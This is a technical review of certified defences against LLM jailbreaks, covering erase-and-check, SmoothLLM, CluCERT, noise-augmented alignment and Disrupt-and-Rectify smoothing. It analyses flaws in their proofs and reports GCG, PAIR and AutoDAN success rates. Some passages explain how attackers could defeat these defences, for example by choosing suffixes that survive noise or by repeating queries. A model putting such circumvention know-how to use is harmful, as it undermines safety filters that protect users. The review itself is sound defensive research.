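Some tasks can still be done accurately after most of the words are deleted. *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for RanMASK, which hides random words, on sorting news articles by topic. When RanMASK hid 40% of the words, accuracy was 96.2% and the median certificate covered one changed word. When it hid 90%, accuracy was still 91.1% and the median rose to five words. A tenth of an article's words is usually enough to reveal its topic. But a harmful request may depend on a combination of two or three words, and a copy that loses one of them can look harmless.

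So far, certificates for harmful-prompt filters cover only a few changes when an attacker can edit any part of the text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) smoothed such filters by replacing random tokens instead of hiding them. The average certified radius on AdvBench requests was 2.02 tokens for a filter built on GPT-4o. It was 6.41 for a filter built on Llama 3 8B when the attacker could change only the text after the request.

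### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

A filter can get a much larger certificate by using the fact that attackers usually add text to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called erase-and-check. To defend against suffixes, it runs an ordinary filter on the whole prompt, then removes up to m tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. It labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

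If an attacker appends 15 tokens to a harmful request and m is at least 15, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. If the filter flags the original, erase-and-check must also flag the attacked prompt, no matter how the attacker chose the 15 tokens. This proof doesn't require noise or statistics.

The certified accuracy therefore equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, and researchers can measure it without running an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, it was 92% on the 520 requests in AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a small text classifier, it was 100% on 120 test requests from the same set. A request that the filter misses in its plain form gets no guarantee. Unlike smoothing, erase-and-check never certifies a wrong "safe" label, because it certifies only the label "harmful".

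Much of the advantage comes from treating a prompt as harmful if even one shortened version is flagged. Kumar and colleagues also worked out that a majority vote over the same versions could cover a suffix at most half as long as the number of tokens erased. With m = 20, that is at most ten tokens, and often fewer.

The same proof covers an inserted block of tokens if the software tries removing every possible block. It also covers "infused" tokens, which are scattered through the prompt, if the software tries removing every possible set. The number of versions to check grows quickly, as shown below for a prompt of 40 tokens.

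| Added tokens covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 611 |
| Up to 6, scattered anywhere | about 4.6 million |
| Up to 20, scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

With DistilBERT, checking for blocks of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, and checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. The harmless prompts in these timing tests averaged only about 14 tokens. Many real prompts have hundreds, which makes checking for scattered tokens impractical with this method.

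Each extra check can also cause a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt, the filter would block 19% of harmless prompts with 21 checks and almost all with 611. The measured rates were far lower. In the suffix tests, both filters accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts, and DistilBERT accepted 98.3% in the test with blocks of up to 30 tokens. Errors on nearly identical versions tend to occur together, and Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT to accept shortened harmless prompts.

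But the harmless prompts were easy. ChatGPT wrote them about subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie. The filter is more likely to wrongly flag a question like "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?", because one of the shortened versions it checks is "How do I kill".

A randomised version is faster but loses the certificate. It checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, and it caught more than 90% of GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens that had been optimised against the filter. It would check the exact original request only about 30% of the time, so most of the detections must have come from versions that still contained part of the suffix. This is further evidence that these suffixes are fragile.

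Erase-and-check does not cover attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR. The rewritten prompt no longer contains the original wording, so no set of erasures can recover it.

### Filling the gaps with synonyms

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing rewording. It counts word substitutions and tries to get larger certificates by making the noisy copies easier to read. The method uses a language model to pick out the most important words of the input and discards the rest. It then replaces a random selection of the remaining words with synonyms, groups the copies by meaning, and takes a vote within the largest group.

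With GPT-3.5 as the classifier and 1,000 copies per input, CluCERT's average radius was 1.58 words for judging whether film reviews were positive, 3.51 for sorting news by topic, and 1.16 for grade-school maths problems. RanMASK, given the same shortened inputs, reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. Wang and colleagues report accuracy for a different model, Vicuna, which scored 91.0% on the reviews and 84.3% on the news with CluCERT, but none of the three tasks involves harmful prompts.

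These radii are less secure than Levine and Feizi's. The radii count changes to the shortened input, but an attacker edits the full text and may be able to influence which words are kept. CluCERT also multiplies Δ by a factor γ, which is meant to be the largest chance that a changed word alters the label of a copy containing it. Nobody can measure that worst case, so Wang and colleagues set γ roughly equal to p by assuming that two events are independent.

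This substitution can decide whether the method issues a certificate. If p = 0.75 and Δ = 0.28, the guaranteed share under the original rule is 0.47, which is too low. With γ = 0.75, it rises to 0.54, which is enough.

Using synonyms also undermines Levine and Feizi's proof, which relies on copies being identical whenever they keep none of the changed words. This holds if the other words become blanks, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so the attacker's choice of words can still affect the copy. CluCERT's radii are therefore better read as estimates of stability than as proofs.

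### Text and images together

Some filters take an image and text together, and an attacker may change both. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that separate certificates for the two inputs do not guarantee robustness when both change. Even if each change is within its certified radius, the two together can still flip the label, because each certificate assumes that the other input stays fixed.

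Their method adds Gaussian noise to the image and replaces random tokens in the text. For every possible noisy pair z, it considers the ratio

γ(z) = (chance of drawing z from the attacked input) / (chance of drawing z from the original)

This γ is unrelated to CluCERT's. The text noise and image noise are independent, so the pair's ratio is the text's ratio times the image's. The worst possible filter would label as "unsafe" the pairs with the lowest ratios, because these are common around the original and rare around the attacked input. The calculation adds up these pairs, lowest ratios first, until they account for the share p measured on the original. The share of the same pairs around the attacked input is then the lowest possible share of "unsafe" labels after the attack. If the text is unchanged, the result reduces to Cohen and colleagues' formula.

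Delattre and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for images with text, using 400 hateful memes whose picture and words each passed as safe separately but not together. On the 100 examples where at least one method gave a certificate for the text, the average certificate covered 3.07 appended tokens. With one appended token, the average image radius was 3.76. Only 38% of examples had a certificate for three appended tokens together with an image change of 0.5, and almost none had one for five tokens or more.

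For changes anywhere in the text, the average fell to 0.33 tokens. One word can turn a hateful meme into a harmless one, so no filter should keep the same label after every one-word change. Adding noise to the whole text also reduced the filter's accuracy. When each token had a 25% chance of replacement, the filter labelled 34% of examples correctly, compared with 94% when the noise affected only the appended region.

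The better figures depend on limiting the noise to the appended region, but an operator who receives a finished prompt doesn't know where the request ends and the suffix begins. Erase-and-check handles this by trying every possible ending. If the operator knew the boundary, deleting everything after it would defeat any suffix. Consistent with this, replacing every appended token raised the average certificate to 8.00 tokens, the maximum considered, though fewer examples qualified.

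The certificates also use a very low threshold, taken from Chen and colleagues. The filter counts an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies are labeled unsafe, instead of more than half. One attack within the certified limits raised the share of copies labeled safe to about 74%. The filter still flagged the input, as certified, but a majority vote would have let it through.

Such a low threshold could cause many false alarms, and the experiments used only examples that the filter had already labelled unsafe. It would also make harmless prompts slow to clear. To establish with 99% confidence that an input is below the threshold, the filter would have to label about 100,000 noisy copies without flagging any. At the speeds Delattre and colleagues measured on a single H100 processor, that would take 7 to 26 minutes per prompt.

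## Do the guarantees carry over to generated refusals?

The theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter covers systems that pick one label from a fixed list. A chat model writes text instead, and ten noisy copies of a harmful request may produce ten differently worded refusals. If each wording counted as a separate label, no label would win a majority and there would be nothing to certify. Robey and colleagues similarly note that generated text often has no single correct version, so they do not consider their method, SmoothLLM, directly comparable to randomized smoothing.

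### Adding a judge to make a classifier

A judge model can turn generated replies into labels. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that takes an image and a text prompt. They kept the text fixed, added Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, and had a second language model judge each reply harmful or harmless. The model and the judge together form a classifier, so the certified radius from Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to the majority label.

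The test used LLaVA 1.6 and harmful requests from an earlier study, in which attackers altered an image to make the model comply. At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was similar to that of ordinary image classifiers. Using 100 noisy copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 copies gave. The 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000 copies. One of the four plotted requests could not be certified because most of the replies to its noisy copies were harmful.

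This is the closest that smoothing theory has come to covering generated refusals, but the certificate applies to the judge's label. Seferis and colleagues address this with a theorem about judge errors. Suppose a share p of the noisy replies is harmless, and the judge mislabels any reply with probability e. The share it labels harmless is then

w = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If w is above one half and e is below one half, p is at least w, so the operator can safely use w in place of p without knowing e.

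That result requires the judge to make both kinds of error equally often. Suppose it misses one harmful reply in five and never flags a harmless one. If only 45% of the replies are harmless, the judge labels 56% of them harmless, and the system certifies a harmless majority when most replies are harmful. Hase and colleagues measured a similar miss rate when they tested Llama Guard 3 on PAIR attacks.

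Seferis and colleagues left noise on characters and words for later work. Most guarantees for text defences instead depend on an assumption about the attack or about the model's noisy replies.

### SmoothLLM's certificate

Robey and colleagues assume that an adversarial suffix stops working once enough of its characters have changed. They call a suffix S k-unstable if, for a fixed request G and any suffix S′ of the same length, the model gives a safe reply exactly when S and S′ differ in at least k positions. If k = 5, for example, the attack still works with up to four characters changed but fails with five or more.

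Hardly any suffix can meet this condition literally, because it requires every sufficiently different string to fail, including any other working suffix that GCG might find for the same request. The assumption can still be a reasonable approximation, since random typing errors would almost never produce another working suffix.

The next step is to work out how often the noise changes at least k characters of the suffix. Let m be the length of the prompt, m_S the length of the suffix, and M the number of positions that the software picks for swaps. The number of picks that land in the suffix follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. The chance that a noisy copy fails to jailbreak the model is

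α = Σ [C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)] · b(i)

where i runs from k up to M or m_S, whichever is smaller. The factor b(i) is the chance that at least k of the i replacements differ from the original characters. It is needed because the software draws from 100 characters and picks the original one 1% of the time. The paper prints C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) belongs, and the formula above corrects this.

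The defence success probability, or DSP, is the chance that at least half of the N copies are safe:

DSP = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N. Half is enough because SmoothLLM treats a tie as safe.

For a prompt of 168 characters with a suffix of 95, which is about the average for Llama 2, α is about 0.991 when q = 10% (16 swaps) and k = 5. With ten copies, the chance that the vote goes wrong is then about one in nine billion.

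| Noise (swaps) | k | α | DSP with ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 5% | 8 | 0.008 | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.991 | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 8 | 0.78 | 99.0% |

The result depends heavily on k, which the operator does not know and the attacker can influence. It also depends on the kind of noise. A patch of 16 characters often falls mostly or entirely on the request, so for k = 5 and q = 10%, α is only 0.59 and the DSP is 82%. This helps explain why patches gave less protection than swaps in the experiments.

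The formula can be checked against Robey and colleagues' results for two copies, where the user gets a harmful reply only if both copies elicit one. Without a defence, about half of the suffixes worked on Llama 2. With k = 5, the formula predicts a success rate of about 0.004% under 10% swaps, but the measured rate was 3.1%. With k = 8, it predicts 2.5% for swaps and 9.4% for patches, fairly close to the measured 3.1% and 11.0%. The key-phrase judge may have inflated the measured rates, and k surely varies between real suffixes, but 8 still fits this attack much better than 5.

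### Noise that also reaches the request

The certificate has a gap whatever the value of k. The definition of k-unstable keeps the request G unchanged, but SmoothLLM makes random character changes throughout the prompt. In the example, about seven of the 16 swaps fall in the request. The proof takes an assumption about the original request and applies it to a noisy one without justification.

Random typing errors can make a model answer a plain harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. A perturbed copy of the prompt that gets a harmful reply this way still counts as safe in α, because the noise broke the suffix.

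A simple correction puts the chance of a safe copy at about α(1 − r), where r is the chance that the model complies with the noisy request after the attack has failed. The table uses the example with α = 0.991 and ten copies.

| Compliance with the noisy request, r | Chance that one copy is safe | DSP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 89.2% | 99.98% |
| 0.3 | 69.4% | 94.8% |
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 61% |
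| 0.7 | 29.7% | 15% |

For most requests to a well-trained model, r is probably close to zero, so the correction makes almost no difference, but for a few borderline requests r may be above one half.

The correction ignores the possibility that errors in the request could also stop an attack whose suffix has changed in fewer than k positions. In this example, that could add at most 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a safe copy, because the suffix already changes in at least k positions in 99.1% of copies. The gain could be larger at lower noise levels.

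### Attacks that fade gradually

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks fail abruptly at some k. They used 500 harmful requests, attacked with GCG and PAIR on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and changed increasing numbers of characters in the suffixes. The attack success rate fell quickly over the first few changes, then levelled off above zero. An exponential curve fitted the results well:

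ASR(i) ≈ a · e^(−bi) + c

where i is the number of changed characters. Such a curve would arise if each change had the same independent chance of hitting a character that the attack needs. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the fitted values were a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. The value of b would mean that about 31% of changes hit a critical character. The constant c is the success rate that remains however many characters change. PAIR generally had a slower decline and a higher c, as one would expect of an attack written in ordinary language.

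They therefore replaced the strict assumption with one that allows exceptions. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, when noise changes at least k of its characters, the chance of a harmful reply is at most ε. The safe share is then at least

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k swaps land in the suffix)

and the DSP formula stays the same. Setting ε to zero gives essentially the original certificate. They also derived a tighter bound, which uses the fitted curve to count copies that fail to jailbreak the model after fewer than k changes.

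In their worked example, an organisation wants a DSP of at least 95% on Llama 2 and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 0.05 at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix, 10% noise swaps 24 characters, and at least six of them are in the suffix 97.8% of the time. α is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that ten copies are typically enough. Their formula gives a DSP of about 99.998% with ten copies and 99.5% with only two, so using ten adds a large margin if ε is right for every suffix.

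### Why a fitted ε is an estimate

An ε of 0.05 may be too low for suffixes that work. The fitted curve begins at about 0.31, which suggests that only about 31% of the suffixes worked before any changes. After six changes, about 4.4% of all suffixes work. If only the suffixes that originally worked can succeed after changes, that is about 14% of the working ones. The certificate concerns an attack that works, so ε should be closer to 0.14. An ε of 0.05 among working suffixes would require k = 13.

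Using 0.14 for every suffix would still give a DSP of about 99.8%. The larger problem is that ε is defined for a single suffix, while the curve averages over 500 requests. If 5% of the suffixes still work on nearly every noisy copy and the rest almost never do, the average is still about 5%, but the vote fails on that 5% no matter how many copies it uses.

An attacker has good reason to look for suffixes that still work after random errors. Anyone can find one by adding such errors to several working suffixes and keeping the suffix that survives most often. An average over suffixes that weren't selected this way is a poor guide to how the attacker's suffix will perform. A worst-case bound would have to cover that suffix too, as Levine and Feizi's bound does for changes of a fixed size.

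The curve also doesn't measure r. The new definition covers noise in the whole prompt, which in theory closes the gap in the original proof. But the experiments that produced the fitted values changed only the suffix, so the estimate of ε doesn't include harmful replies caused by typing errors in the request.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that they tested only 7-billion-parameter models and that an operator would have to refit the curve for each model, attack and kind of noise. Their own data include an example of why this is necessary. For patches on Llama 2, the fitted curve falls below 0.05 only after 28 changes, so no choice of k would give ε = 0.05 for the 24-character patch in their worked case.

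### Noise-augmented alignment

In February 2026, Cheng and colleagues published a defence for which they claim a worst-case guarantee against token changes. They train the model to work with incomplete prompts, then hide tokens at random, as in Levine and Feizi's method.

The training shows the model harmful and harmless prompts with varying shares of their tokens hidden, and rewards the correct safety label or a refusal. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for three passes through the data. They took harmful examples from 80% of AdvBench and kept the rest for testing.

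When a prompt arrives, the system works as follows.

1. The software separates the fixed text, such as the system's instructions, from the tokens that the user can change.
2. For each copy, it keeps all of the fixed text and a random share of the user's tokens, for example 70%.
3. It stops the model from paying attention to the other tokens but leaves their positions in place, so the word order stays intact.
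4. The model labels each copy safe or harmful, and the software counts the votes.
5. The software abstains if the lower confidence bound on the leading label's share is not above one half, and otherwise computes a certified radius.

Let ρ be the chance that a copy keeps none of the r tokens that an attacker changed. For n user tokens, of which k are kept,

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

As in Levine and Feizi's method, the attacker can influence only the remaining copies, whose share is 1 − ρ. In the worst case, all of them move from the leading label to the other one. If p is the leading label's share before the attack, it keeps its majority only if

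p − (1 − p) > 2 − 2ρ

The proof derives this condition, which matches Levine and Feizi's bound. But the theorem and the algorithm have 1 − 2ρ on the right-hand side. That weaker condition reduces to p > 1 − ρ, which guarantees only that the leading label keeps more than zero votes.

Suppose the software keeps 70% of the tokens in each copy and an attacker changes one token. The changed token appears in 70% of the copies. If the label "harmful" had 95% of the votes before the attack, it may have only 25% afterwards, so the prompt could pass as safe even though the published rule would still certify it.

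The next table shows the maximum number of changed tokens each rule could certify, alongside the median radius the paper reports. The maximum assumes the best case, where all 100,000 copies, the number used in the experiments, agree.

| Tokens kept | Limit from the proof | Limit from the published rule | Reported median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 90 | 28 |
| 30% | 1 | 26 | 21 |
| 50% | 0 | 13 | 15 |
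| 70% | 0 | 7 | 8 |

At the recommended setting of 70%, the proof supports no certificate, even for one changed token, so the paper has no valid proof for its certified accuracy of 89.4% against GCG at that setting, with an average radius of 14.6 tokens. The reported radii at 50% and 70% are also larger than the published rule allows, so they cannot have come from the procedure as described.

Even with the correct rule, the guarantee would be narrow. The researchers include insertions and deletions among the attacks they consider, but the proof compares prompts of equal length. An inserted token shifts every token after it, so the copies no longer match.

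The measured protection was good, and it does not depend on the theorem. With 70% of the tokens kept, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. AutoDAN's fell from 72.1% to 1.5%, and that of TAP, which refines fluent prompts by searching over many variations, fell from 68.9% to 0.8%. With SmoothLLM, success rates in the same tests were between 3.5% and 8.2%. However, GCG's high starting rate differs sharply from the findings of Mia and colleagues, where GCG failed completely on Llama 3.1 8B.

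It is harder to judge how much the defence harms ordinary use. One table lists accuracy on harmless material, apparently the multiple-choice test MMLU, as 96.5% without the defence and 94.1% with it. Another table lists MMLU accuracy at the same setting as 67.9%. None of these figures measures how often the model labels a sensitive but harmless question as harmful.

The reported response time rose from 0.85 to 1.95 seconds, which almost certainly excludes the time needed to process the 100,000 copies used for certification. All the certification runs together took about 450 hours of H100 processor time.

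### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, published in May 2026, combines the typing errors of SmoothLLM with the rewrites of Semantic Smoothing. The errors are meant to damage the attack before a rewrite restores readable language, so the model does not have to answer garbled text.

The method has four steps.

1. The software makes N copies of the prompt and damages about q% of each, using random changes to characters or whole words.
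2. A language model repairs each copy with one of the seven rewrites from Semantic Smoothing, such as a summary or a paraphrase. The software picks the rewrite at random or with a trained policy.
3. The protected model replies to every repaired copy, and a judge labels each reply an acceptance or a refusal.
4. If more than half of the replies are acceptances, the model answers the original question. Otherwise, the user gets one of the refusals, chosen at random.

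The theorem is about the vote. If α is the chance that one repaired copy draws a refusal, the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value. For ten copies and a 95% chance of refusing, α must be at least about 0.89.

The paper describes the bound as tight, but the exact binomial formula gives the same result with an α of only about 0.70. With fewer than six copies, the theorem would require an α above 1, so it offers no guarantee. The binomial formula still offers one, and with two copies an α of 0.78 is enough.

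The theorem does not show that α is large enough for any particular attack. To connect α with the amount of noise, the paper assumes

α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq

and calls L a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant normally limits how fast a function can change, whereas here L has to be a minimum rate at which refusals increase with noise. Nothing in the proof guarantees such a rate, and the paper does not measure L. A fluent attack might keep α low at every noise level that leaves the prompt readable.

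The experiments suggest that this happens. The table shows attack success rates for the version with the trained policy against attacks built for the undefended models. The last two columns give the share of checkable instructions that the model followed.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed, no defence | Instructions followed, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 95.2% → 0% | 98% → 20% | 80% → 38% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
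| Llama 2 7B | 49.4% → 0% | 12% → 2% | 31% → 1% | 36.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.4% → 1.0% | 32% → 10% | 60% → 38% | 61.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 56% → 12% | 64% → 31% | 63.2% | 61.2% |

AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 38% of requests to Vicuna and Qwen2.5. If every attacked prompt had met the theorem's condition for a 95% guarantee, fewer than 5% of the attacks should have succeeded, so many of the prompts must not have met it. The guarantee in the title therefore covers only prompts for which the model already refuses most of the repaired copies.

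As a practical defence, the method did better than its two predecessors on every model. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 52% of the time against SmoothLLM and 22% against the trained version of Semantic Smoothing. When PAIR could adapt to the method, its success rates were 22% on Vicuna, 2% on Llama 2, 12% on Qwen2.5 and 16% on GPT-3.5, only slightly higher than for the replayed attacks. PAIR was the only adaptive attack tested.

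Mixing character and word changes seems sensible because each works better against a different attack. In a separate comparison, GCG succeeded 3% to 10% of the time against character changes and 17% to 26% against word changes. PAIR succeeded 72% to 78% of the time against character changes and 50% to 60% against word changes.

Each copy requires a rewrite as well as a reply. In the timing test, a prompt took 0.7 seconds with one copy, 1.6 with two and 7.7 with ten. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 was at most 1% even with two copies, so an operator worried mainly about that attack could use two and avoid most of the delay.

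### Comparing the four guarantees

The table compares the four text guarantees on the points that matter for a generated refusal.

| | SmoothLLM | (k, ε) version | Noise-augmented alignment | Disrupt-and-Rectify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability or safety | Chance of a safe vote, if the suffix is fragile | The same, with fragility estimated from tests | Stability of a label, which may be wrong | Chance of a refusal, if most copies already draw one |
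| Changes covered | One given suffix | One given suffix | Replaced tokens only, after correcting the rule | Any, but only if α is high enough |
| Source of the labels | A judge, treated as perfect | A judge, treated as perfect | The protected model | A judge, treated as perfect |
| Effect of asking again | A new chance each time | A new chance each time | Small if the vote uses many copies | A new chance each time |
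| Reply shown | One of the noisy replies | One of the noisy replies | Not specified | A noisy refusal, or a new reply that had no vote |

None of the four gives a worst-case guarantee against rephrasing. The two SmoothLLM certificates require a suffix whose changed characters can be counted, but a PAIR prompt has no clear boundary between the request and the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted curves for PAIR, but these describe the effect of typing errors in existing PAIR prompts, not what happens when PAIR writes a new one. In Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, each new wording has its own α, which would have to be measured.

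Repeated queries weaken a guarantee that holds with a fixed probability per vote. At a DSP of 95%, an attacker who sends the same prompt 14 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one harmful reply. Keeping that chance below 5% over 100 tries requires a DSP of about 99.95%. The worked case by Kumarappan and Mehrotra sets no limit on the number of tries.

The last row of the table matters most for generated text. Standard SmoothLLM returns one of the replies the judge labelled, so the result of the vote applies to that reply, apart from judging errors. This is no longer true when the system votes on one set of replies and then generates another.

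Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing has this problem when the majority vote is for acceptance. Its judge labels replies as acceptances or refusals, not as harmful or harmless. Suppose a summary removes the harmful part of a role play and leaves an innocent question. The model answers the question harmlessly, and the judge correctly records an acceptance. If this happens with most copies, the system answers the original prompt with the attack still in it. The paper's formula uses the plain request at this step, but the system receives only the attacked prompt and cannot separate the request from the attack.

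SmoothLLM's variant for preserving usefulness has the same problem, but more severely. It answers the unaltered prompt unless every copy produces a harmful reply. In the example with α = 0.991, the ten copies would practically never all produce harmful replies, so the formula would give a DSP of almost exactly 100%, even though the user would get the reply to the working attack nearly every time.

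The measured rates for PAIR, like those for GCG, do not fit that description. They were 43% on Vicuna and 25% on GPT-4, almost the same as with standard SmoothLLM. Whatever the program did, a certificate for the noisy replies cannot cover a reply that the model writes afterwards.

Noise-augmented alignment outputs only a label, so the question does not arise for the method itself. An operator could use it as a prompt filter and send a fixed refusal whenever the label is "harmful". A valid certificate for that label would then also cover the refusal, because the model would not generate the refusal text. For prompts labelled "safe", the model would still generate a reply, which the certificate would not cover.

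### Using a conditional guarantee to choose settings

Defenders of these certificates can answer that a conditional guarantee can still be useful. Robey and colleagues present theirs as a way to choose N and q under a simplifying assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra likewise work back from an organisation's target to the settings.

The formulas do help with this, because they let an operator compare settings without running any attacks. In the earlier example with k = 8, raising q from 5% to 10% increases the DSP from nearly zero to 99%. Adding copies while leaving q at 5% would not help, because more copies only make the already more common reply more likely to win the vote. Even with k = 5 and q = 5%, where α is almost exactly one half, going from ten copies to twenty lowers the DSP slightly, from 62% to 59%.

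However, more noise always looks better under the formula alone, because the formula includes only damage to the suffix. More noise also makes replies less useful and may raise r. An operator would need to measure both effects at each setting and put r into the formula. The best q would be high enough to break the attacks the operator expects but low enough for the model to recognise a harmful request.

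The argument holds as long as nobody mistakes the result for a worst-case proof. Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn in *Position* that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves become a security risk. A "95% certified" figure applies only to attacks like those in the test set, each sent once. A company that reads it as a limit on all jailbreaks might remove other safeguards.
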